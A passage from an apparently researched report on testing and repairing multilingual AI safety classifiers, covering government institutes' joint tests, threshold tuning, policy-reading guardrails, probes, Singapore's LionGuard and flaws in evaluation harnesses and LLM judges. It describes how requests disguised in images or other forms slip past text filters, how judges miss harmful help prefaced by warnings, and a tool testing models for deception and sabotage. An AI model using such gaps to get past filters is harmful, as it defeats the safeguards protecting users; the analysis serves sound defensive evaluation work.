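The test, PolyGuardPrompts, may also make the classifier look better than it is. It was translated from a collection called WildGuardMix, and the list of the classifier's training sources includes 49,550 records from WildGuard, though the developers say the test shares no English source material with their training data. The test includes none of the seven African languages in the training data, such as Amharic and Hausa, so it can't show whether the classifier works in them.

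In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a safety classifier that covers 100 languages by training it on 13. They started from XLM-R, a language model that turns text in any of 100 languages into lists of numbers. They translated the same sentences into all 100, averaged the numbers for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they picked one or two languages with plenty of training data, such as Hindi, Arabic and Finnish. They translated about 30,000 labelled examples into the chosen languages and trained the classifier on them. They expected a classifier trained on Hindi to also work in Marathi, because the model represents the two languages similarly.

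Their main test of unseen low-resource languages covered 11 of the remaining 87. The larger version did nearly as well in these languages, on which it had no safety training, as in English. Its F1 score, averaged over six test sets, was 86.3 in English and ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese) in the unseen languages.

F1 scores can hide over-flagging, however. Two of the six sets, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. The smaller version scored 91.5 on HarmBench in Javanese and 80.9 in English. Given HaloGuard's experience with Chinese, an auditor should check how much harmless Javanese the classifier flags before concluding that it recognises harm better in a language it never trained on.

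The low-resource test sets were machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection written for particular cultures, the larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of relying on translation. The average for unseen languages is therefore evidence that the classifier can work on translated English requests, but weak evidence that it would work on what people in Georgia or northern Nigeria write. Anyone can check the smaller version, which is public, but the larger one had not been released when the paper appeared.

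### The government institutes' joint tests

In early 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, ran a joint exercise in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij and colleagues report that Singapore led the work, with institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight chatbot models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so their results don't describe separate classifiers either. But their methods would suit a classifier test, and their comparison of human and automated judges applies to any test that scores a chatbot's answers.

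The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its rules). The institutes added more than 6,000 translated prompts, which native speakers checked. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Each institute then had local annotators read the answers in one to three languages.

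Annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, within about 10 to 15%. Some kinds of harm had larger gaps than the average. French results differed from English by about 1% overall, but both models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on requests for private information and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

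Some comparisons used too few prompts to show much. On one set, a model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of the Japanese prompts and 89.6% of the English ones. With 48 prompts in each language, that is a difference of one answer.

The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. A developer who filters such a model's answers therefore has to test the filter in those languages as well as in Cantonese.

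A third AI model judged all the answers, and the institutes compared its verdicts with the annotators'. The verdicts differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. Kiswahili was one of those four, so a language with few digital resources isn't always harder for an automated judge than a language with many.

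An overall disagreement rate can make an automated judge look better than it is. Japan's institute published a breakdown for 800 answers, 400 from each of two models. Annotators found 111 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of those. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. The judge and the annotators therefore agreed on acceptability for 93% of the answers, but a tester who relied on the judge would have reported fewer than half of the unacceptable answers.

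The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Some mistakes had more to do with language and culture. Refusals in Farsi often start with an explanation, since a blunt no can seem impolite, and the judge usually missed a refusal unless it came first. It also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who uses illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

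The human verdicts were an imperfect standard. Annotators in at least some languages could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated the measured agreement. Only one person evaluated the Farsi answers. In Korea, reviewers often disagreed about borderline answers, and one reviewer changed their mind on a second reading.

Zhang and colleagues found better agreement with GPT-5.2, a newer judge. It matched one human evaluator on 93% of 300 answers and the other on 97%. Agreement was higher in English than in Bengali, Chinese or Javanese, but those differences are uncertain because there were only 30 answers per language. Both evaluators were among the paper's authors, and they relied on Google Translate for most of the languages.

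The network's next exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The exercise used two automated judges this time, but annotators could again see their verdicts. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the 158 tasks. The other 148 came from existing English-language test sets, so most of the exercise still measured the effect of changing the language rather than the policy.

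### What a local test requires

A regulator that wants to test a filter on its own population should first give each test item two labels, one for what the company's published policy requires and one for what local law requires. If the filter breaks the company's policy, the classifier or its threshold is at fault. If it follows the policy but the result is illegal or absurd locally, the company has to change the policy, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. These labels would have prevented the confusion over the *Waste Land* prompt.

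The regulator also needs a set of matched translations to compare the filter's results in the local language and English, and a set of items written by local people to test how it handles slang, mixed languages and harms specific to the country. Both sets must include plenty of harmless text, some of it completely ordinary, or the test will miss the fault that HaloGuard's developers found in Chinese.

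Native speakers are hard to replace with AI for translating test prompts and checking the translations. HaloGuard's developers report that models typically refused to translate between 5% and 20% of harmful prompts, depending on the language. One Swahili refusal passed an automated check and ended up in the data as if it were a harmless prompt. A model they used to check Amharic translations rejected 29 of 30 that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate.

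The number of test items needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. With 400 harmless items, a 10% false positive rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, as does a 10% miss rate with 400 harmful items. If native speakers take five minutes to write each item, 800 items take about 67 hours. Having two people independently label every item adds 27 hours if each label takes a minute, and having a third person settle disagreements on 15% of the items adds two. At $30 an hour, the total is about $2,900 per language, excluding legal advice and management. Running the items through a moderation API would add 32 cents at the $0.40 per thousand calls that Microsoft charged in 2024.

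Testing a chatbot takes much more work, because its answers vary and someone has to judge them. Ten answers to each of 800 prompts would take one reader more than 130 hours at a minute each. An automated judge can reduce the work if people check it by grading a random sample of the answers before seeing its verdicts. In the Japanese results, the judge accepted 748 answers, 59 of them (8%) wrongly. Annotators who read 200 of the 748 could have estimated that error rate to within about 4 percentage points and corrected the total.

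A regulator also needs to be able to run the test itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes that led each of the network's three published exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from labelling answers to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model, though Adan and colleagues don't claim that it couldn't have. They argue that an institute that supplies only translations and labels can't choose what to test, repeat a test after an update or decide what to publish.

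Technically, a regulator needs only an account to test a moderation API, or a rented computer to test an open-weight classifier. Singapore's government has gone further and built its own classifier for the way people there write. To test a filter inside a chatbot, a regulator depends on the company for enough queries, a stable version and, ideally, a way to switch the filter off.

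## Adapting a classifier without retraining it

An outsider who has found an error can sometimes correct it without changing the classifier's weights. Anyone who receives the classifier's scores can move the threshold, and some newer classifiers let users rewrite the policy. An outsider can also add a second model that predicts when the classifier is wrong. If the weights are public, a small add-on can check the classifier's internals for signs of a mistake. Outsiders can also replace the classifier by training a small new one on top of a general language model, which sometimes takes only minutes. Researchers have tried all five methods, and each fixes some errors but not others.

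### Moving the threshold

Choosing a new threshold takes a few hundred harmless and a few hundred harmful texts, labelled by people. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers the catch rate much more for some classifiers than for others. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-weight classifier from the company Reflection and compares it with seven other open models on 3,195 requests, 1,479 of them harmful. The comparison uses each model's default decisions, then the lowest threshold at which the model flags no more than 5% of the harmless requests. The table covers six of the eight models. Its default catch rates are calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarm counts.

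| Model | Harmless requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught by default | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | about 91% | 78.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.1% | about 88% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | about 87% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.7% | about 82% | 66.1% |
| Shieldstral | 17.4% | about 70% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 4.8% | about 65% | 66.1% |

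By default, DeepSeek's model caught almost as many harmful requests as Iris and raised fewer false alarms. Meeting the false-alarm limit meant adjusting its threshold to eliminate at least 63 of its 148 false alarms, but it then missed about 600 of the 1,291 harmful requests it had caught before. Iris had to eliminate at least 114 false alarms and missed about 180 harmful requests it had previously caught.

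DeepSeek's model does badly because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The testers turned the verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities of the words for "violation" and "safe". *Shieldstral* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no measure how strongly the model leans towards each answer. If z_yes is ahead by 2, the score is 0.88. If it is ahead by 8, the score is 0.9997. A model that has just argued its way to a conclusion usually leans heavily towards it, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. A false alarm and a correct catch may then both score above 0.999, and a threshold can hardly separate them.

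Reflection built the benchmark and labelled it under the same policy that Iris had learned, which probably exaggerates Iris's lead. This matters less when comparing each model with itself at two thresholds. All the requests were in English.

Iris returns a separate score for each of 14 kinds of harm, so a user can set a stricter threshold for child safety than for fraud. But changing thresholds cannot add a new category, or help where a classifier scores harmless texts higher than harmful ones, as Google's service often did on ToxiGen.

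### Rewriting the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that an ordinary classifier infers the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the written policy in its prompt, along with the text to be judged, and its user can edit the policy at any time. Several have appeared in 2026. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose users can narrow, widen or add rules, and *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one that checks a text against each numbered rule separately.

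OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each model reads a policy, reasons in writing about a text and returns a label. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they were built from. This scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. On ToxicChat, which involves a single short policy, the gain over the general-purpose models was only 3 to 4 points of F1.

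Writing a policy takes no labelled data, but testing it does. For *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) wrote a 106-line policy for a filter that stops programmers from sending passwords, personal data and business secrets to AI coding tools. They tested it on 927 synthetic prompts, many of them in Korean. With gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the filter stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. When they replaced the policy with a one-line instruction, it stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts, so the result depended heavily on the policy's wording.

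The researchers improved their first draft in about 15 minutes by studying the filter's mistakes on 435 already labelled prompts and adding ten lines. Labelling the prompts probably took much longer. One new rule told the model to block text with Korean confidentiality markings. In the final test, three of the 17 false alarms involved harmless Korean words that sound like those markings.

The same policy worked less well in other models. Ministral 8B blocked 89.7% of the sensitive prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 86.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B blocked 64.1%. Llama also blocked 14.7% of the harmless prompts. The paper's abstract gives the range for the four models as 86.4% to 96.5%, which excludes Llama's 64.1%. The experiment changed the model but not the policy, so it can't show how well any of the four would adapt to a new policy.

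Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested a change of policy in *CourtGuard*, a system that looks up relevant passages in a set of policy documents. One copy of a language model then argues that a text breaks the rules, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. The researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested the system on 100 edits to the encyclopedia. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each judged 90 correctly, while the ordinary gpt-oss-20b judged 86 correctly. The researchers call CourtGuard's improvement over the ordinary model significant, but the sample is too small to support that. Even in the best case for CourtGuard, where it got right every edit that the ordinary model did plus four more, two equally good systems would differ by that much by chance about one time in eight.

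CourtGuard also depends on the documents it can consult. CourtGuard's accuracy on one set of jailbreaks rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when the researchers added OpenAI's usage policies to an industry safety standard. Its debate process makes it slower than a single classifier.

Some models barely respond to changes in the policy they are given. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied five policies to the same set of about 60 image pairs, each made up of a harmful picture and a copy with the harmful part edited out. The most permissive policy allows everything. Under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, 59% of the pictures are unsafe. Under the policy that allows everything, the general-purpose model GLM-4V-9B flagged every picture, and QwenGuard-7B, which was trained as an image filter, flagged 84%.

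GLM-4V-9B still had an F1 score of 73.4 under the strictest policy, slightly below the 74.2 that a filter would get by flagging every picture, with 100% recall and 59% precision. An auditor who tested only that policy could easily conclude from the respectable score that the model was following it.

Piao and colleagues also trained a model to follow changing policies. Its best version averaged 49.4 over the five policies, up from 48.7 for the model they started from. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces a more revealing measure, which uses images whose correct label flips when the policy changes. A filter that ignores the policy gets at least one of the two labels wrong. Outsiders could test a text filter the same way by writing two policies that require opposite decisions on the same sentence.

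General-purpose models can apply a written policy better than classifiers built to read policies. Ovalle and colleagues gave Reflection's 14-category policy to six of the models they tested. The three general-purpose models had F1 scores of 86 to 89 on requests, and the three specialised policy readers had 74 to 77. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly worse than the smaller one. But the general-purpose models needed 5 to 14 times as much computing power per item as Iris, while the specialised ones needed 2 to 3 times as much.

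OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. It also finds its own policy-reading model too slow to check everything, so smaller classifiers select what that model checks. Rewriting a policy can fix a missing or unclear rule, but it can't fix a model that misinterprets a dialect or fails to use text it was given.

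### Adding a model that predicts mistakes

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds a second model that takes a text and the guardrail's decision and estimates whether the decision was correct. The second model doesn't need scores or access to the guardrail's internals, so it suits filters that return only a yes or no. Since there are only two possible decisions, the operator can reverse one that the second model flags as wrong.

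The Microsoft researchers collected about 46,500 labelled items from 13 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract data and harmless text. They ran the items through three open-weight guardrails, which they used as substitutes for closed ones. They prepared the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. This imitates the distribution shift that occurs when a filter is deployed.

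In one version, the second model was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. In a cheaper version, an OpenAI model converted the text into a list of numbers, which a small neural network took as input. The table gives each guardrail's average accuracy before and after correction.

| Guardrail | Alone | With GPT-5.4, best prompt | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
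| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 70% |

The weakest guardrail gained the most, about 25 percentage points on average. Results varied widely between datasets. The best prompt for Qwen3Guard raised accuracy on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

After GPT-5.4 corrected the guardrails' judgments, the weakest guardrail had the highest accuracy. This suggests that GPT-5.4 was mostly replacing those judgments with its own. GPT-5.4 might do just as well without a guardrail, so an operator who can afford to send it every text should test it alone too.

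The second model can also rank decisions by how likely they are to be correct, if it returns probabilities. GPT-5.4 didn't, so the researchers used the small network and several fine-tuned models instead. The guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of the test items. An operator could keep the top-ranked 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of 10%, and send the rest to a stronger model. An auditor with a company's logs could look for missed harm by reading the lowest-ranked "safe" decisions first, which should take much less reading than a random search.

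The probabilities are unreliable on new material. Even in the best case, they were off by about 20 percentage points on average, so an auditor can't add them up to estimate a filter's overall error rate and still needs a random sample with human labels. The second model also can't correct mistakes it shares with the guardrail, and the researchers found some that all their versions missed.

Anyone can build such a model for a closed filter, using queries to the filter and labelled texts. But the operator holds the users' messages that the model is meant to check. Faulkner and colleagues had in mind companies that have promised not to let staff read those messages. For cases where even a model isn't allowed to process them, they tried a version that takes only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each text as input. This version changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 points.

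### Reading the classifier's internal signals

A classifier may have noticed something important about a text even if its verdict ignores it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to recover this information with probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal numbers. A probe takes the numbers z₁ to z_d that the classifier computes just before its verdict and calculates

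P(wrong) = σ(w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b),

where σ is again the sigmoid. The weights w and the constant b come from examples labelled under the user's own policy. After an adjustment that makes the probabilities match observed error rates, the wrapper reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

The researchers use one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict means the classifier missed something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it blocked something harmless. These mistakes have different signs, so a single probe has to trade off detecting one against detecting the other. Two probes beat one in all 60 paired comparisons.

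Sandoval and Topcu tested three open-weight classifiers on two English datasets of 16,422 and 11,708 items, each a prompt with a chatbot's answer. GPT-5-Nano labeled each item according to a written policy. The wrapper raised agreement with those labels for every classifier on both datasets. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0%, and the smallest was from 93.2% to 94.5%. The wrapper caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed.

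Some of these catches came with more false alarms. Beaver, the classifier with the largest gain, went from flagging 1.8% of harmless items to 8.8%. In three of the six combinations, however, the wrapper caught more harm while flagging fewer harmless items, which changing the threshold cannot do.

When the probes received only the classifier's final score instead of its internal numbers, overall agreement changed by at most about five points, but in every comparison they caught a smaller share of the harmful items the classifiers had missed. The classifiers had rated most of those items safe with high confidence, so the scores gave little sign of a mistake. An outsider with access only to a moderation API therefore loses much of the probes' benefit.

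The wrapper can also add a rule that a classifier wasn't trained on. The policy counted a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers weren't trained on this rule and, on one dataset, caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of the rules they were trained on. The wrapper reduced the gap to less than 2 points. But it also learns the labeller's mistakes. When the researchers scored the results against human labels instead of GPT-5-Nano's, agreement improved in only four of the six combinations.

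They then simulated changing traffic by gradually adding a kind of harm that the probes hadn't seen. They ran 100 of these trials on Llama Guard 3, using ten kinds of harm. The probes' estimates raised an alarm each time, and the researchers labelled new items and refitted the probes. In 79 trials, the system then met its earlier standard to within 5 points, usually after 600 new labels. However, the new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 trials, so "repaired" overstates the result in some of them.

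Using as many labels as the dataset could supply, up to 3,720 per case, raised the number of successes only to 87. A probe can only use information that the classifier already computes, so the other 13 cases may have failed because the classifier didn't compute what the probes needed.

### Training a small new classifier

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, wanted a filter for Singlish, an English creole that mixes in words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish has insults that outsiders are unlikely to recognise. "Ceca", for example, is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India and has become a slur for Indian nationals. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes the agency's first classifier.

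The team collected 8.9 million comments from local forums, but few were harmful. So they took 69,000 texts from threads that dealt with controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest. Three language models labelled all 138,000 texts. Their instructions explained Singlish slang and defined seven kinds of harm, partly with Singapore's own rules in mind. The team trained the filter that separates safe from unsafe text on only the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.

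Foo and Khoo checked this method on 200 difficult texts that they had labelled themselves. They dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. Even with the extra texts from heated threads, only 6% of the 138,000 texts were unsafe, and just 82 encouraged self-harm.

The classifier has two parts. A general language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a much smaller model learns to turn those numbers into a harm score. On Singlish, the best versions beat OpenAI's moderation API, Perspective and Llama Guard by 14% at telling safe from unsafe text, and by up to 51% at naming the kind of harm. But the same three language models labelled both the training and test texts, so the comparison favoured a classifier that had learned to reproduce their labels. The lead might have been smaller with human labels.

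In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed for training. They froze OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, and trained only the small classifier on top, which takes up 3.2 megabytes. Retraining it takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. They again used language models to label the 26,207 training texts, this time choosing the three of six candidate models that agreed best with six human labellers.

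They tested the result on 17 datasets. On one set of Singlish texts it had an F1 score of 88.1, compared with 69.6 for Amazon's, the best commercial service, and 64.0 for OpenAI's. Its results on general English were mixed. On OpenAI's public moderation set it scored 70.5, below all six outside systems, though Microsoft's was only 0.1 points ahead. It got a perfect score on another English set, but that set contains only harmful prompts and so can't reveal false alarms.

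Performance depended mainly on local text. A version that learned only from Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, while one that learned only from public English datasets averaged 45.3. Using both raised the average to just 81.5. Another agency that wants to copy the method should therefore focus on collecting local people's writing. Machine translation is a poor substitute, since the results got worse when Tan and colleagues added comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil.

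LionGuard 2 also works in Chinese and Malay, although almost none of its training texts are written wholly in those languages. It can do this because OpenAI's embeddings represent similar meanings in different languages by similar numbers. LionGuard 2 works less well in Tamil, where it scored 66.6 on the same collection, while Google's service scored 73.4. None of the embedding models that the team tried did well in Tamil, and the small classifier can't recover distinctions that the embeddings lack.

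LionGuard 2's dependence on OpenAI's embedding model is a risk. If OpenAI changed the model, the same sentence would produce different embeddings, and GovTech's published weights would no longer fit them. GovTech would have to re-embed its training texts, retrain the classifier and repeat its tests. Retraining would be quick, but the new embeddings might be worse for Singlish. If OpenAI withdrew the model, downloaded copies of LionGuard 2 would have no usable input.

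Tan and colleagues measured how much a change of supplier would have lowered performance in 2025. With embeddings from five other models, the Singlish score fell from 88.1 to between 44.6 and 64.2. At least one row of the results seems to contain an error, because a Cohere model and a Qwen model have identical figures in three languages, but all the alternatives scored far lower. Newer embedding models may do better. An agency that needs stable results can use an open-weight embedding model and keep its own copy, as long as it accepts any loss of accuracy.

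### Who can install the repair

An outsider can use any of these methods to show that a better filter is possible, but only the operator can deploy it. A company that uses a moderation API in its own app operates that app's filter, so it can change the threshold or add LionGuard 2 the same day. A regulator or researcher who finds the same improvement can only recommend it.

Operators can have good reasons to say no. In the PolicyGuard test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 0.67 seconds to check a typical prompt and more than 2.4 seconds for the slowest 5%, a delay many chatbot users would notice. Park and colleagues didn't test their filter against determined attackers. And an improvement on an outsider's test set may disappear in real traffic, which only the operator can sample.

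An outsider's proposal is more persuasive if it gives the false positive and false negative rates before and after the change, measured on texts not used in the adaptation. It should also include the cost and delay per message. The operator can then run the adapted filter alongside the live one for a few weeks and compare their decisions before switching.

### What fine-tuning access would add

With fine-tuning access, an outsider could try to repair errors that come from the way a classifier represents a text. Sandoval and Topcu tried this on one of the 13 cases that their probes couldn't fix, in which the new material was disinformation. After using 3,720 labels without lasting improvement, they fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 of the labelled items, and it caught 6.3 percentage points more of the harmful material. In four of five runs it also blocked too many harmless items, but after the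 researchers refitted the probes with 300 more labels, all five runs met the standard. This is a single case, but it shows how an auditor could look for the cause of an error. If a probe can fix the error, the classifier already has the information but doesn't use it in its verdict. If only fine-tuning helps, the information was probably missing or hard to extract.

Fine-tuning doesn't always add much. In an early trial, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on about 31,000 Singlish sentences and compared it with a small classifier trained on OpenAI's embeddings. Llama Guard scored 89.8 against the small classifier's 85.8 on the Singlish collection, but the small classifier was slightly ahead on the team's own test set, at 82.9 against 82.1. Fine-tuning took 16 hours on a data-centre chip, while training the small classifier took one minute on an ordinary processor. A regulator that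 had asked a lab for fine-tuning access would have gained at most four points over the small classifier.

Fine-tuning can also damage what already works. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on three of their five policies, one at a time, and tested it on all five. Training on the strictest policy raised the model's score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4. Its accuracy under the policy that allows everything fell from 47.5% to 40.7%, and its scores on the other three policies changed by less than 4 points. When trained on the policy that allows everything, the model learned to call every picture safe and scored zero on the other four policies. An auditor who fine-tunes a classifier therefore has to repeat the whole original test, including the languages and kinds of harm that the repair wasn't meant to affect.

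## How reliable the testing tools are

The error rates an outsider shows to an operator usually come from a harness, the software that runs a test. Regulators can download good harnesses for free, but a tester can still credit a filter with refusals that came from the model behind it, rely on a judge that grades answers incorrectly, use wrongly labelled prompts, or test a version of the product that the public doesn't use.

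### What a harness contains

A released harness typically includes a set of test prompts, a connection to the system under test, a judge that scores the answers and a program that turns the scores into a report. The judge may be a rule, such as a search for a fixed phrase, but it is often another language model with written instructions. If the harness saves the answers, a tester can score them again with a different judge.

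AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect can run multi-turn conversations, test models that use tools, and have another model grade the results. AISI has since published dozens of ready-made tests and a program called Scout for analysing records of test runs. In June 2026 it released parts of the wider software it uses for its own evaluations.

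Singapore's Project Moonshot is for companies that want to test their own applications. The AI Verify Foundation built it with IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator. According to Singapore Law Watch, it can check whether an application can handle local languages and cultural contexts, and it includes modules designed to provoke bad behaviour. Moonshot was in beta in 2024, but the AI Verify Foundation has since announced a general-availability version and a separate tool for checking a company's procedures against 11 governance principles.

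Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates its test conversations as it runs. An "auditor" model talks to the model under test in simulated situations, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. The Decoder reports that Petri is built on Inspect. Anthropic says that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to a non-profit evaluator in May 2026. The transfer should make Petri more credible as a test of Anthropic's competitors.

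Running a harness requires an account or a rented computer, money for queries, and someone who can program. Adapting it to local law means changing the prompts and the judge's instructions. If the regulator wants to test a filter, the harness should also record the filter's input and output separately from the main model's answer.

### Who refused?

When a chatbot with a filter refuses a request, either the filter blocked it or the main model declined it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard, an open-weight classifier that reads only text, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open-weight models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

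| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setup in the last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. The evaluator took the plain version from the benchmark's records. When the filter read it, 1% of requests got harmful answers, compared with 25% to 48% when the filter read what the attacker had sent. A typical results table would describe all three rows the same way, as one filter tested on the same models and requests.

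An evaluator who runs the filter can easily count its blocks separately from the main model's refusals. When the filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal sentence and never queries the main model, so no request can count as both. Zhang and colleagues needed no new queries to do the count, because they could search the saved answers for exact copies of that sentence and then have a judge count the refusals among the rest.

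An outsider doesn't know the filter's fixed refusal sentence and may not be able to tell it from the main model's own polite refusals. Hackett and Garraghan, whose work the paper cites, distinguished the two with an F1 score of 0.98, using clues such as response times and writing style. That took a research project, whereas the evaluator, who knows the sentence, needs only a text search. A provider can solve this problem by labelling the filter's refusals, as Anthropic does in its developer interface.

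Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting the first data, which raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance. So they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model, filter and request type. Both predictions held, and a repeat of the disguised-request tests gave almost the same counts.

The filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the filter acts first and its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In one test with InternVL3, the filter blocked 28 disguised requests, but there were only nine fewer harmful answers than without it (48 instead of 57), a difference that could be due to chance. A share of 0% doesn't mean the whole system is unsafe either. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 on its own, while Pixtral, behind the same filter, gave harmful answers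 to 59.

### When the harness gives the filter too much

Supplying the plain request helped some defences more than others. With WildGuard, it lowered the share of harmful answers by 24 to 47 percentage points. With ECSO, in which the model checks its own answer and rewrites it if it seems harmful, the share fell by 12 to 36 points. It made no significant difference to SemanticSmooth, which generates answers to several paraphrases of the request and picks one by vote.

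The largest error came from a test of ECSO on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ECSO seemed to cut harmful answers by 63 points, but when it received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points and could have been due to chance. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the reduction was about the same either way.

The researchers had predicted that the plain request helped ECSO mainly by making its harm check more accurate. But when they tested one step at a time, giving the plain request to the harm check made little difference. In the two tests with a large overall effect, most of the effect came from the step that rewrites the answer. When that step received the plain request, the model was no longer responding to the disguised one, so the test measured its reaction to a different prompt.

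The way the software stores prompts makes this mistake easy. The reference implementation uses a single prompt field for every step, so it can't store what the attacker sent separately from the plain request in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other harnesses and a widely used benchmark. That benchmark stores both versions side by side without labelling them. One harness stores the plain request but never uses it, another tests a defence that reads only the model's answer, and a third keeps the two versions in separate, documented fields.

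The paper's abstract is too sweeping when it says that this audit found "the same structural gap", because none of those three harnesses gave its defence the plain request. The only inflated results the researchers could document were their own. The audit is good evidence that the mistake is easy to make, but not that it is common. A regulator can check for the mistake by printing the text the filter received for a few prompts and comparing it with the text the harness sent.

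### Errors by the judge

Changing the judge can greatly change the result. When Zhang and colleagues switched the judge from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini on the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share rated harmful fell from 83% to 68%. In a comparison of four judges, the rates differed by a factor of two to four on the type of request that caused the most disagreement. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that had the structure of harmful help but lacked the harmful details.

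All four judges agreed on which of two conditions was safer, so a comparison made with one judge is more reliable than the rates themselves. Readers can't compare rates between papers that use different judges.

If a regulator has its own definition of harm, writing the local law into an LLM judge's instructions may have little effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned in training. The regulator can check this by giving the judge two opposite policies and seeing whether its verdicts change, the same test that works for filters.

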